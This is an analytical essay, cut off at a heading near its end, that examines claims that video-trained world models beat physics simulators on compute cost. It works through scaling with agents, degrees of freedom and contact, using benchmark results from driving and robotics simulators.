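# Video-Trained World Models, Physics Simulators and the Cost of Simulation

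## The argument and the terms it uses

Robots, self-driving cars and computer-controlled game characters can learn to act by practising in a simulated world before they act in a real one. The usual way to build such a world is to write down the rules of motion and have a computer calculate what follows. More recently, researchers have also trained neural networks on recordings until they can predict what comes next, then let the machine practise inside the predictions. The two methods compete for some of the same jobs, and much of the dispute between their supporters is about cost.

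Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a railway station at rush hour, with forty people in view, some pulling suitcases. As the robot begins to turn left, the simulation has to produce the next tenth of a second.

A physics simulator is a program that computes the next state of a scene from written equations and rules. MuJoCo and Nvidia's Isaac are well-known examples. The simulator represents the station as a long list of numbers, including each body's position and speed, the angle of every joint, the mass of a suitcase and the friction of the floor. It applies gravity and the forces from the robot's motors, checks which bodies touch, calculates the contact forces that stop them passing through each other, and moves everything forward by a small time step, often a few thousandths of a second. It repeats this until the tenth of a second is up. The equations cover the robot and the suitcases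 but not why commuters walk where they do, so a programmer has to supply a rule, such as heading for platform 4 and slowing down when anyone comes within a metre. If the robot steers by camera, separate software draws the image its camera would receive.

A video-trained world model is a neural network, trained largely on video, that predicts what comes next given the present scene and an action. It does not need the list or the equations. Its input is the last second or so of camera pictures and the command to turn left, and its output is the next picture, or a compressed code for it. In that picture the commuters drift and sidestep roughly as people did in the training footage, though nobody wrote a rule for them. However, nobody can look up the friction of the floor, because the model does not store it as a number.

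A video model generates or continues video that looks similar, but it does not take an agent's actions as input. An agent is anything in the scene that chooses its own actions, such as a robot, a driver or a pedestrian. Given the same clip, a video model would produce a believable continuation in which the robot turned left, stopped or carried straight on, but the robot's steering would not affect which one it produced.

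The policy is the system that learns to choose actions from observations. Given a camera image, it might output "turn left", and the simulator or world model then uses that action to generate the next image. A rollout is one simulated run of this loop over a series of steps.

The gap between a video model and a world model fits into two lines of notation, which McCormick and De Witte (2026), in *World Models*, give early in a long essay subtitled *Computing the Uncomputable*. Packy McCormick writes the newsletter Not Boring, where the essay appeared in March 2026, and Pim de Witte runs the AI company General Intuition. They write the video model as

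P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ),

the probability of the next frame given the present one, and the world model as

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next state given the present state and the action taken in it. Elementary probability connects the two. If the state and the frame are for the moment the same thing, a forecast without the action is an average of the forecasts with it, weighted by how often each action occurred in the footage:

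P(next | now) = Σₐ P(a | now) × P(next | now, a).

Suppose that robots in the training clips stop for children 95 times out of 100. A video model will then nearly always show the robot stopping, even though a policy needs to learn what happens when the robot fails to stop.

A video frame shows only part of the state of the world. A man standing behind a pillar in a station is part of the station's state but doesn't appear in the frame. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) therefore start from a hidden state that changes according to the agent's actions and that the agent observes only partially. A network that learns from video has to use its memory of earlier frames to fill in what the current frame leaves out. The team warn that a network can generate strikingly realistic video and still be an unreliable basis for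 control if it loses track of what is out of sight or gets the effects of actions wrong.

They also report that the field has no agreed definition of "world model", and product names support this. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) uses the term for a network that generates images, video and 3D scenes from pictures and text. De Witte uses it more narrowly, for a model that takes an action and generates the next scene, and this is the sense that matters for practice. A developer can turn one kind of model into the other by further training. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), for example, describes a world model built on the company's video model Gen-4.5. The new model accepts camera movements, robot commands and audio, and generates frames in real time.

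### The argument in two versions

De Witte set out his case in Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition* (2025), a podcast interview published on 6 December. He said he had wanted to work out a proper answer for people who kept asking why he did not simply simulate the data he needed. He argued that the compute a simulation needs rises very quickly with three variables: the number of agents, their degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways a body can move, for example one for each joint of a robot arm), and the information that each action reveals. He used speech to illustrate the third. Somebody who calls out "water" in a station gets a few glances, while somebody who calls out "fire" empties the hall, and a faithful simulation has to be able to produce either response.

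De Witte concluded that at some point it makes sense to bet as heavily as possible on video, whether by transferring what a network learns from it or by generating the environments with world models. This sort of unpredictability is very hard to program, and the footage that world models train on is already full of it. He gave no formula and did not say where that point lies.

The essay, three months later, goes further than the interview, in which De Witte claimed that the compute needed for simulation grows fast enough for simulators to lose eventually. McCormick and De Witte imagine a football stadium and estimate that simulating N fans in a traditional engine takes at least O(N) or O(N²) work, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the number of fans or to its square. A world model, they write, covers the whole stadium in one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network,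 using a fixed amount of compute however complicated the scene becomes.

Put together, the argument needs six premises.

1. The compute that a physics simulator needs rises steeply with the number of agents in the scene.
2. It rises steeply with the degrees of freedom of each agent.
3. It rises steeply with the information that each action reveals to the others.
4. The compute that a world model needs does not rise with any of these.
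5. Video contains the dynamics that matter for acting.
6. What a network learns from video carries over to real machines.

Therefore, beyond some level of complexity, learning from video is the better bet.

The interview version of the argument doesn't need the world model's cost to be fixed, only to rise more slowly than a simulator's. Even with a fixed cost, though, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. If the simulator's cost for one step is a + bN + cN², where N is the number of commuters and a, b and c depend on the program and the hardware, and the world model's cost is a constant K, then the simulator's cost will always exceed K once N is large enough. The robot's owner wants to know whether that happens at five commuters, five thousand or five million, and neither the interview nor the essay contains values for a, b, c or K that would settle it.

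The essay's wording also makes its case look stronger. McCormick and De Witte write that a complex scene does not "exponentially slow down" a world model, which implies that it does exponentially slow down a physics simulator. But the growth rates they give are O(N) and O(N²), and neither is exponential. Under O(N), doubling the number of people doubles the compute. Under O(N²), the rate for checking everyone against everyone else, it roughly quadruples the compute: twenty people make 190 pairs and forty make 780. If compute grew exponentially, doubling with each extra person, going from twenty people to forty would multiply it by about a million.

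The number of possible futures can grow exponentially with the number of people in a scene. If each of forty commuters in a station can go left or right, there are 2⁴⁰ joint outcomes, about a trillion. But a physics simulator doesn't have to list them all. It can sample one outcome at random, run it, and then sample another, as a world model that generates video does. The same question applies to both: how many samples does a policy need before it has encountered enough of the outcomes that matter?

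De Witte claims less than his essay's rhetoric might suggest. He told Latent Space that he was not betting against simulation and that he expects a large market to remain for traditional engines, especially where video is hard to get. He gave no examples, but the inside of a pump would presumably qualify. This view also fits his business. General Intuition sells access to a model that receives frames and returns actions, and he named game developers and makers of game engines among its early customers. They would use the model in place of hand-written controllers, so it is meant to work inside conventional simulators as well as outside them.

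De Witte has a large financial stake in the rest of the argument. His company, General Intuition, trains on gameplay clips that players share through its sister company, Medal. In a June 2026 post, according to PYMNTS's *General Intuition Aims to Raise Capital at $6 Billion Valuation*, the company described its work on world models as a way to "generate infinite training environments". The post also announced a funding round that valued the company at $2.3 billion. Takahashi (2026) reported in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models* that by the end of September the valuation had reached $6.2 billion and the company had raised more than $650 million in total. The essay is partly a company's account of its own strategy, and McCormick tells his readers that de Witte's team have a view about the best way to build these systems.

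### Three things that "cost" can mean

The O(N) estimate and the fixed pass both concern step cost, the compute needed to advance one scene by one time step. The argument also relies on authoring cost, the human and machine work needed to build a scene and specify how things in it behave. McCormick and De Witte write that in a traditional engine somebody must code every possible behaviour, with rules for each type of reaction to a goal. Writing these rules is an authoring cost, but they immediately go on to say that the computational cost grows with the number of agents.

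The work of writing a simulation can be very different from the compute needed to run it. A programmer might need only an afternoon to simulate a thousand commuters who all obey one rule, though running the simulation might take a good deal of compute. Simulating one commuter who responds believably to a fire alarm, a lost child and a robot in her way takes next to no compute, but could take a programmer years to write. For this reason, it seems to me that De Witte's "water" and "fire" example is too easily treated as a compute problem. Most of the difficulty is in knowing what people would do, and once somebody has written that down, running it may take little compute.

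Authoring a simulation can be the bottleneck even when the scene has no crowd. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, describes jobs in warehouses and factories where the robot and its workspace barely change but the packages arrive in new positions and the cables bend differently every time. He writes that simulation reduces physical testing for these jobs, but that building one that captures whatever determines success is labour-intensive. A world model shifts some of this work to gathering video and training the model, which somebody still has to do and pay for. The fixed amount of compute for a forward pass includes neither.

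Experience cost is the number of steps a policy needs to learn a task multiplied by the step cost. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn a reward, can take an enormous number of steps. In an invented but plausible example, a policy that needs 100 million steps would finish training on one machine in about 28 hours if each step took a thousandth of a second of computing, and in 58 days if each took a twentieth of a second. A step cost that never rises can therefore still be too high for training. A world model that generates twenty frames a second is fast enough for a person to play in, but slow for training a policy unless many copies run side by side.

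Steps on a real machine take even more time and bring more wear and accidents, so the case for learned models is clearest there. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues for them on those grounds, adding that privacy and safety can rule out direct practice even in purely digital settings. The older evidence comes from Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows a program 100,000 steps of real play on Atari games, about two hours. McCormick and De Witte recount that IRIS, a 2022 system from two researchers who went on to co-found General Intuition, beat human players within that allowance by doing the rest of its practice inside a learned model. The learned model saved steps in the real game, but the result did not show that it took less computing to run than the game. That would be astonishing, since an Atari game needs hardly any computing.

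### Two things that "transfer" can mean

De Witte offers a choice between video transfer and generated environments, which are two routes from video to a working robot. They need separate names because they can succeed or fail independently.

Simulator transfer means that a policy trained inside a simulator or world model keeps working on a real machine. McCormick and De Witte describe an early demonstration that involved only games. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network on a car-racing game and a shooting game, let a policy practise inside the network's predictions, and then moved the policy back to the actual game, where it still worked. McCormick and De Witte also cite Comma.ai, whose driver-assistance software, openpilot, runs on ordinary cars with a driving policy the company trained inside a world model.

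Pretraining transfer means that a network trained to predict video needs less action data to become a policy. The developer keeps the network's weights and trains it further to output actions. This doesn't require a practice world. Runway's openly released model *Praxis-1*, for example, uses the company's video pretraining to control real robots.

The premises about simulation cost apply directly to only one of these routes. If a robot maker takes a pretrained video network and teaches it to act from recorded demonstrations, no policy practises in the station, so nobody has to pay to simulate forty commuters. Video pretraining then competes with paying for more demonstrations, and it could be a good investment even if everything de Witte says about the compute needs of physics simulators is wrong. General Intuition is pursuing both routes. De Witte told Latent Space that its agents had got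 a long way just by copying players' recorded actions, and that world models are for a later stage, when the company wants to turn clips of crashes and other mishaps into scenes where a policy can practise and earn rewards.

He has given few details in public about real robots. In GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, he says that the company moved its models onto them much faster than it had expected, but he gives no success rates. The most striking robot result in the essay comes from conventional simulation. McCormick and De Witte report that MolmoBot, a set of robot models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, trained entirely in simulation and then handled real objects without further training. They quote Dhruv Shah, who worked on it, as saying that on tasks that are easy to simulate it beat leading vision-language-action models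 (policies built on models pretrained on images and text) that had trained on thousands of hours of real data. They find this encouraging because they aim to widen the range of tasks that are easy to simulate. The result supports conventional simulators at least as well, for the tasks that are already easy to simulate.

The same essay divides the problem of transfer into how well skill carries over to bodies with different degrees of freedom, to different sensors, and to more complicated surroundings. General Intuition avoids most of the trouble with bodies and sensors by using only cameras and machines that a person could steer with a game controller. McCormick and De Witte call the surroundings the only remaining question. They grant that choosing the right action among a thousand people in a stadium is fundamentally harder than choosing it on an empty field. If so, a network that uses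 the same compute for both may well do worse in the stadium. A reader made a related objection in the comments at Not Boring, arguing that a person who imagines a full stadium forms a vague impression with almost no detail, and that the skill lies in learning which parts can safely be left out, though a robot in the station could not leave out the commuter directly in front of it.

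## How simulation cost grows with the number of agents

De Witte's first premise is that a physics simulator's compute needs rise steeply as more agents enter the scene. At each time step in the station, the simulator does four things for every commuter. It collects what the commuter could perceive, such as the positions and speeds of people nearby. It passes this information to a rule or policy that returns an action. It moves the commuter according to that action and the equations of motion. Then it checks whether the commuter's body now overlaps anybody else's.

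Deciding and moving take about the same work per commuter however many others there are, so doubling the number of commuters roughly doubles that work. Sensing and checking involve pairs of commuters, and comparing every pair among N commuters takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is the O(N²) in McCormick and De Witte's essay.

A crowd simulation can skip checks between people too far apart to affect each other, such as commuters on platforms 1 and 9. It can divide the floor into a grid of squares as wide as the greatest distance at which two people affect each other, and assign each person to a square. Anyone close enough to affect a given person must then be in the same square or one of the eight around it. Assigning N people to squares takes about N operations. If the nine squares searched for each person hold about k other people, checking takes about kN operations, so the total is O(N)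 as long as k stays roughly constant.

A tree does the same job when agents are spread unevenly. The program draws a box around each agent, a larger box around each cluster of boxes, and so on up to a box that holds the whole scene. If a commuter's box doesn't touch the box around platform 9, the program skips everybody inside it. Building and searching the tree takes roughly O(N log N) work. The logarithm grows slowly, and for 60,000 agents the base-2 logarithm is only about 16.

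Simulators designed for training policies check for collisions in thousands of separate worlds at once on a graphics processor (GPU). A lecture in Stanford's *Simulating Virtual Worlds for Training* (2024) describes a stage that finds overlapping boxes and a later one that examines the exact shapes of the few candidates left. In the lecture's example, one step across 16,000 worlds took 7.9 milliseconds, about half a microsecond per world, including the physics and a simulated laser scan of each agent's surroundings.

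### A stadium with 60,000 fans

McCormick and De Witte write that traditional computers and game engines would take years to simulate the thousands of people at a Manchester United match. They don't give an exact crowd size, but with 60,000 people, comparing everyone with everyone else means 60,000 × 59,999 ÷ 2, or about 1.8 billion pairs at each step. If each fan interacts only with the ten nearest, there are at most 600,000 pairs, about one three-thousandth as many.

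Even the wasteful method would take only about a fiftieth of a second on a GPU that performs a trillion operations a second. Comparing two positions needs perhaps ten arithmetic operations, so 1.8 billion comparisons need about 18 billion.

A footnote in the essay exempts crowds made "wildly unrealistic", for instance by having everybody jump at every goal no matter who scored. So the claim is about a believable crowd, and most of the years would go into authoring it, which is work that counting pairs of agents doesn't measure.

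Crowding is one limit of the neighbour shortcut. Suppose that commuters react to anyone within five metres and that the station hall covers 1,000 square metres. With 40 people in the hall, each has about three others in range. With 400 people, each has about 31, and with 4,000, a dangerous crush, each has about 314. Because the hall stays the same size, every tenfold rise in the crowd multiplies the number of interacting pairs by a hundred, so computation again grows quadratically. At 4,000 people the grid still saves work, but only by a factor of about 4.4, because the nine squares searched for each person cover 225 of the hall's 1,000 square metres.

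As a crowd grows, the computation for collisions increases more slowly than the computation for reactions. Because bodies take up room, a person can touch only a handful of others even in a crush, so the number of touching pairs grows in proportion to the crowd. Computing how pushes pass from body to body is harder and is part of the cost of contact.

The other limit is distance, since a fan can see and hear the far stand and no small square of the grid holds everything that affects her. The program can often still avoid checking every pair by having fans respond to a shared quantity. All 60,000 can react to one ball, which takes 60,000 lookups. For a song, the program can total the singing in each of 100 blocks and have every fan respond to the 100 totals, which takes six million lookups instead of 1.8 billion. Astronomers simulate gravity in a similar way, treating a distant cluster of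 stars as a single mass. Sharing quantities doesn't work when everyone has to respond separately to each distant individual, as on a trading floor where dealers signal to one another across the room.

### What driving simulators have achieved

Traffic is a good test of how computation grows with the number of agents, because every road user reacts to others and researchers want to simulate billions of steps. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya et al., 2024) describes a simulator, built mainly at New York University, that uses the maps and starting positions of real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company. The simulator supports hundreds of agents in each world and uses a tree of boxes to avoid checking every pair of agents for collisions, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents.

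GPUDrive reached a peak of 2.3 million agent steps a second, where one agent step means advancing one road user by one time step. That count includes parked cars. The peak was around 200,000 for road users that had somewhere to go, which averaged about 11 per scene. After 15 hours of training in GPUDrive, policies reached their goals 95% of the time on 1,000 scenes, but these were the same scenes they had trained on. The team describe the trained drivers as extremely aggressive.

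Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple, is the stronger counterexample. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes running 38,400 worlds in parallel on one eight-GPU machine, with up to 150 road users in each world. The simulator checks for collisions by assigning vehicles to squares of a grid and comparing only those that share a square. Each driver perceives at most the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, which also limits the computation needed for each driver's sensing, though a driver might miss something.

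The machine simulated and learned from 4.4 billion agent steps an hour, about 1.2 million a second. That is 42 years of driving every hour, for under $5 per million kilometres. The longest training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, and at that price would have cost less than $8,000. If a football fan took as much computation to simulate as one of these drivers, the same machine could advance all 60,000 fans by one step in about a twentieth of a second. Each step in Gigaflow represents three tenths of a second, so the simulation would run faster than real time. Fans aren't drivers, so this is only a rough guide.

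Adding agents in Gigaflow also produces more training experience. One neural network controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and learns from what happens to all of them, which is called self-play. A world with 150 road users takes more computation per step than a world with one, but it gives the network up to 150 times as much experience. A delivery robot would gain less from simulated commuters, because they don't move or choose routes as it does.

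The policy then drove in three public tests without having trained on any of them. CARLA is a simulated town with scripted hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax are built on recordings of real traffic. The policy beat the best earlier result on each, including those of systems that specialised in that test. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other drivers running red lights. All three tests are simulated, and the researchers say that claims about real roads must wait for work on transfer from simulation.

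Later systems are faster. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, reports 1.3 million agent steps a second on one server GPU and 2.8 million on eight, with pedestrians, cyclists, trucks and traffic lights included. The team trained a driving policy by self-play on nuPlan's maps, with no recorded human driving, and it scored 94.2 out of 100 on the standard nuPlan test, just ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8. On InterPlan, a set of harder scenes with roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner. In a separate test, a policy trained only in five synthetic towns did almost as well on real maps as policies trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes.

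Speeds like these are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues measured GPUDrive at only 11,000 to 22,000 agent steps a second in their own training set-up, and they list Gigaflow at 530,000, less than half the speed calculated from Gigaflow's hourly total. Some of the difference probably comes from what each team counts, such as parked cars or the time spent training the network. Even at 11,000 agent steps a second, the lowest of these speeds, a simulation of the station's forty commuters at ten steps a second would run about 27 times faster than real time.

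These simulators need little computation because they simplify the scene. They treat cars as boxes on a map and give the policy a list of positions and speeds instead of a camera picture. Gigaflow also detects collisions without working out what the crash does to the cars. Wu and colleagues report that simulators that draw photorealistic streets, such as CARLA, run at tens of frames a second. Small, plain images are much faster to draw. Stanford's lecture describes an indoor navigation system that drew its pictures and trained on them at about 13,000 frames a second on one GPU. If the delivery robot steers by camera, drawing the station may well take more computation than simulating everybody in it.

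### Making simulated people behave like people

De Witte replies, with good reason, that a simulator can move boxes quickly without modeling what people do. Some of the best evidence for this comes from researchers who train by self-play.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, because its reward rules out neither. Copies of that policy coordinate well with one another because they share the same odd habits, but they run into problems with human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this drift from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads.

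Gigaflow got round the problem with a reward made of nine separately tuned terms, including penalties for leaving the lane, braking too hard and running red lights. This moved the authoring work from the rules of behaviour into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues replaced most of that work with 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They trained a small network to imitate the recordings, then penalised the self-play policy for straying too far from it. The training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. In tests among vehicles that replayed real human journeys, the share of runs with a collision that was the policy's fault fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for a leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. The replayed vehicles couldn't react, so this tested fitting in with human traffic more than negotiating with it.

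The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how realistic simulated road users are. An entrant receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recorded traffic scene and has to simulate the next eight seconds, 32 times over, for as many as 128 road users. As *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains, the score reflects how probable the real road users' behaviour was, judging by the simulated versions. It combines nine measures covering speed and acceleration, distances and collisions, and keeping to the road. Wu and colleagues give these results for the 2023 edition:

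| Simulated road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Move at random | 0.155 |
| Carry on in a straight line | 0.324 |
| Stay still | 0.501 |
| Gigaflow policy | 0.619 |
| TerraZero policy | 0.632 |
| The recorded human behaviour itself | 0.722 |

The scores are easy to misread, since road users who never move get 0.501, partly because standing still avoids most collisions, and the real recording gets only 0.722. The two self-play policies score a little over halfway between these, which is impressive for policies that learned without any human driving data.

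Models that imitate recorded drivers do better. In the 2024 edition, the best imitation model that Wu and colleagues list scored 0.766 for vehicles, against 0.740 for their policy. For pedestrians and cyclists, their policy scored 0.688, while a self-play policy guided by a model of human behaviour scored 0.729. In the 2025 edition, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists SMART-R1 at 0.7855 and notes that imitation models dominate the top of the table. That score isn't comparable with the 0.722 because, as *RLFTSim* (2026) notes, the 2025 formula includes running red lights, which earlier editions didn't measure.

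The leading imitation models work rather like language models. They learn from recorded tracks of real traffic to choose each road user's next short movement from a fixed vocabulary. A conventional simulator still handles sensing, holds the map, updates positions and checks for collisions. This weakens McCormick and De Witte's claim that somebody must code every possible behaviour in a traditional engine, because a developer can keep the engine and have a model learn the behaviour from data, without generating any video of the crowd.

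Learned behaviour does take more compute per step, though, because a network has to run for every agent. SPACeR used a large imitation model to guide self-play and trained for one billion steps, a limit that Cornelisse and colleagues attribute mainly to the compute needed to run that model. Their own much smaller network let them train for 20 billion. In the formula a + bN + cN², better behaviour increases b, while the neighbour search keeps the cN² term small. A realistic crowd therefore takes more compute per person, but the compute per person need not rise as the crowd grows.

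The Challenge covers only eight seconds of traffic, and Wu and colleagues warn that many learned traffic models react weakly to the car under test and get worse as a simulation goes on. Roads are easier to simulate than the station because lanes and signals limit what people are likely to do next. Simulating commuters realistically would require recording many of them first, whether the model produced positions or video.

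## How simulation cost grows with degrees of freedom and contact

The traffic simulators that run billions of steps treat a car as a box on a map, but De Witte's second premise concerns bodies with many moving parts. The delivery robot in the station might have an arm with seven joints and need to lift a parcel off a trolley, or its maker might replace it with a humanoid that has 29 joints. Whether compute rises steeply with these degrees of freedom depends on how the simulator calculates a single time step.

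### One time step

Each simulation step starts from the angle, q, and speed, v, of every joint. The simulator adds up the motor torques, gravity and the effects of the arm's own motion, such as the outward pull on a swinging forearm, and calculates the acceleration each joint would have without contact. It then finds the contact forces and corrects the accelerations for them, giving a. After a time step of h seconds, the new speed is v + h·a, and the new angle is q plus h times the new speed.

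One equation links the forces to the accelerations:

M(q) a = τ − c(q, v) + Jᵀf

M is a table of inertias with a row and a column for each joint, τ holds the motor torques, and c covers gravity and the effects of motion. f holds the contact forces, and Jᵀ converts a force at some point on the body into torques at the joints.

Every joint can affect every other, so an arm with n joints gives n equations in n unknowns. Solving them by ordinary elimination takes work proportional to n³. A humanoid with 29 joints has 35 degrees of freedom, because its whole body can also move and turn in six ways. Solving its equations by this method takes 125 times as much work as solving those of a seven-joint arm.

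In 1983 Roy Featherstone published the articulated-body algorithm, whose computation grows only in proportion to n, the number of degrees of freedom. It relies on a quantity that measures how hard it is to accelerate one link of a robot when the links beyond it are attached by movable joints. Similarly, a porter who pushes a trolley carrying a crate on frictionless rollers has to accelerate only the trolley, but if the rollers are locked, he has to accelerate the crate too.

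The algorithm makes three passes along the arm. It first works outward from the shoulder to the hand, adding each joint's motion to the velocity of the link before it. It then works back from the hand to the shoulder, calculating how strongly each link resists a push. The hand contributes its own inertia, and every other link has its own inertia plus whatever part of the next link's resistance passes through the joint between them. If I is the inertia of everything beyond a joint and s is the direction in which the joint can move, the part that passes through is

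I − (I s)(I s)ᵀ / (sᵀ I s).

For the crate, I is its mass m and s is 1, so the formula gives m − m²/m = 0. In the last pass, the program starts from the base, whose acceleration is known, and finds each joint's acceleration in turn. Each pass does a fixed amount of arithmetic per link, so the humanoid takes about five times as much work as the arm. MuJoCo does build the table M, partly because its contact calculation uses it, but skips the entries that are always zero, such as those linking the left arm to the right, to save work.

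Measured simulation speeds do not closely follow the number of degrees of freedom. *MuJoCoUni* (2026) reports speeds for four robots on a CPU running 16 threads. A robot hand with 16 degrees of freedom ran at about 1.8 million steps a second, and a four-legged robot with 18 ran at 1.2 million. An arm with nine ran at 410,000, and a humanoid with 56 ran at 290,000. The shapes and contacts in each robot's model probably account for much of the difference.

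### Why contact costs more

The parcel rests on the trolley at its corners. A contact force can only push, and it acts only while the surfaces touch. If g is the gap at a corner and f is the force there, then g ≥ 0, f ≥ 0 and g × f = 0. Friction adds two sideways forces, so each contact has three unknowns. The combined size of the sideways forces cannot exceed f times the friction coefficient.

The unknown contact forces depend on one another. When the gripper lifts one corner of the parcel, the other corners carry more weight, and the parcel may tilt and start to slide. In a stack of ten parcels, the lowest bears the weight of the other nine, so a program that corrects one contact at a time must sweep through the stack repeatedly before the forces at the bottom are right.

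Each contact can stick, slide or separate, so 48 contacts have about 8 × 10²² possible combinations. A simulator does not try them all. MuJoCo allows surfaces to overlap very slightly, which turns the problem into finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. It approaches that point through repeated corrections, and the user can limit how many it makes.

Simulation speed depends as much on how many pairs of body parts a program checks for collision as on how many touch. Al-Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, timed the Unitree G1 humanoid on two versions of MuJoCo that run on a GPU. MJX checks all 502 pairs that could collide, while MuJoCo Warp first discards the distant ones. With 8,192 robots in parallel on one Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card, MJX reached 7,574 control steps a second and MuJoCo Warp reached 377,642. Keeping only the contacts between feet and floor, which left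 14 pairs, made MJX more than nine times faster but sped up MuJoCo Warp by less than 5%.

Nvidia's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* reports that MuJoCo Warp ran 252 times as fast as MJX for walking and 475 times as fast for handling objects on a workstation GPU. On the G1 humanoid, Al-Hafez and colleagues found a 17- to 50-fold speedup when every body part could collide, but only about a threefold speedup on a task with five contact pairs. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how many unnecessary collision checks MJX performs in a given scene.

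Human bodies are harder to simulate than robots. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) describes a simulated person with muscles, whose shoulder joints move together and whose whole body can make contact. The set of active constraints keeps changing, and MJX works best with fixed-size arrays, so the team chose MuJoCo Warp. The simulation needed two-millisecond time steps to keep the muscles and contacts stable.

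A comparison of seven engines puts contact and joints side by side. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, simulated a robot arm making random movements and, separately, a block of 27 loose cubes falling on a floor. They used one RTX 5070 card and a time step of a hundredth of a second. Six engines could run both scenes:

| Engine | Arm, steps a second | Falling cubes, steps a second | Slowdown |
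|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11,124,000 | 22,340 | 498 times |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3,541,000 | 166,000 | 21 times |
| MJX | 1,905,000 | 5,340 | 357 times |
| Isaac Lab | 1,851,000 | 471,890 | 4 times |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 73,750 | 2 times |
| MuJoCo Playground | 135,000 | about 30 | about 4,500 times |

The cubes have 162 degrees of freedom, six each, and the arm and its gripper have nine. Two engines slowed down by far less than that factor of 18, and three by far more. The slowdown ratios are rough because Zhang and colleagues ran each engine with as many copies of the scene as fit in memory, and that number varied. Still, the ratios depend at least as much on the software as on the physics. Speed also doesn't measure accuracy. The seventh engine, Madrona, was the fastest on the cubes, but in a separate collision test its cubes slid much too far because its friction was too weak.

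### Cloth, soil and water

A simulator needs six numbers to describe the position and orientation of a rigid suitcase. A towel has no fixed shape, so the simulator might represent it as a grid of 50 by 50 points, each with three coordinates, or 7,500 numbers in total. Springs or similar constraints connect each point to its neighbours, so pulling one corner affects the whole towel.

The time step shrinks as well. A light point on a stiff spring vibrates quickly, and if a simple method's time steps are too long to follow the vibration, its errors grow until the simulated towel flies apart. The longest safe step is proportional to √(m/k), where m is the point's mass and k is the spring's stiffness. For a solid sponge, halving the distance between points gives eight times as many points and halves the safe time step, so the simulation takes 16 times as much work. More elaborate methods allow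 longer steps but must solve many linked equations at each one.

*CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in a simulator built for surgical robots. On one RTX 4090, a pole balanced on a cart ran at 2.03 million steps a second, while pushing a soft object ran at 8,860, about 230 times slower. The soft-object simulation reached its top speed with only about 512 copies running, because each copy took a large share of the GPU's capacity. The team uses a fast, approximate method for soft tissue and says that more detailed methods often need too much computation for robotics.

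In *Learning the Right Abstraction*, Harry Zhang and Dan Negrut (2026) of the University of Wisconsin-Madison timed simulations of the same military off-road vehicle on different ground. They ran Chrono, an engine that engineers use for detailed vehicle simulation, as a single process on a desktop processor.

| Ground | Time step | Steps a second | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and rigid | 2 ms | 3,657 | 7.31 times |
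| Bumpy and rigid | 2 ms | 3,324 | 6.65 times |
| Soft soil | 0.5 ms | 304 | 0.152 times |

Bumps slowed the simulation by about 9%. Soft soil made it 48 times slower, so 15 seconds of driving took about 100 seconds to compute. The soil simulation needed four times as many time steps, and each step took 12 times as long because the soil consists of about 14 million particles. The vehicle has the same degrees of freedom in all three rows. A separate model, a tracked vehicle with an arm, ran at only 0.279 times real time on rigid ground because its tracks make stiff contacts that also need half-millisecond steps.

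Zhang and Negrut then trained a neural network on recorded Chrono drives. It predicts changes in only 15 numbers, including the vehicle's velocity and tilt and the load on each wheel, and does not track the soil particles. It also receives a label for whether the ground is rigid or soft. They trained a driving policy entirely inside the network and then tested it in Chrono, where its median distance from the intended path on soil was 18 centimetres, compared with 85 centimetres for a policy trained in a model of rigid ground only.

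The network ran 2,048 vehicles on one GPU and simulated about 1,750 seconds of driving every second, 11,500 times Chrono's speed on soil. That ratio compares a whole GPU with a single CPU process, and each of the 2,048 vehicles ran slightly slower than real time. For the tracked vehicle, training involved about 98 million decisions a tenth of a second apart, or 114 days of driving. At the measured speed, one Chrono process would need more than a year to simulate that much driving, while the network took about ten minutes.

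This is good evidence for part of De Witte's conclusion, because training policies in a learned model took far less computing once the physics grew detailed enough. However, the soil increased the computing needed, rather than the number of joints, and the network learned from a physics simulator instead of video. At the speed in the table, its soil recordings alone would take Chrono about 53 hours to compute. Zhang and Negrut did not test their policies on real vehicles, and they left out grasping and impacts, which may be hard to reproduce with a smooth learned model.

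### Thousands of scenes on one GPU

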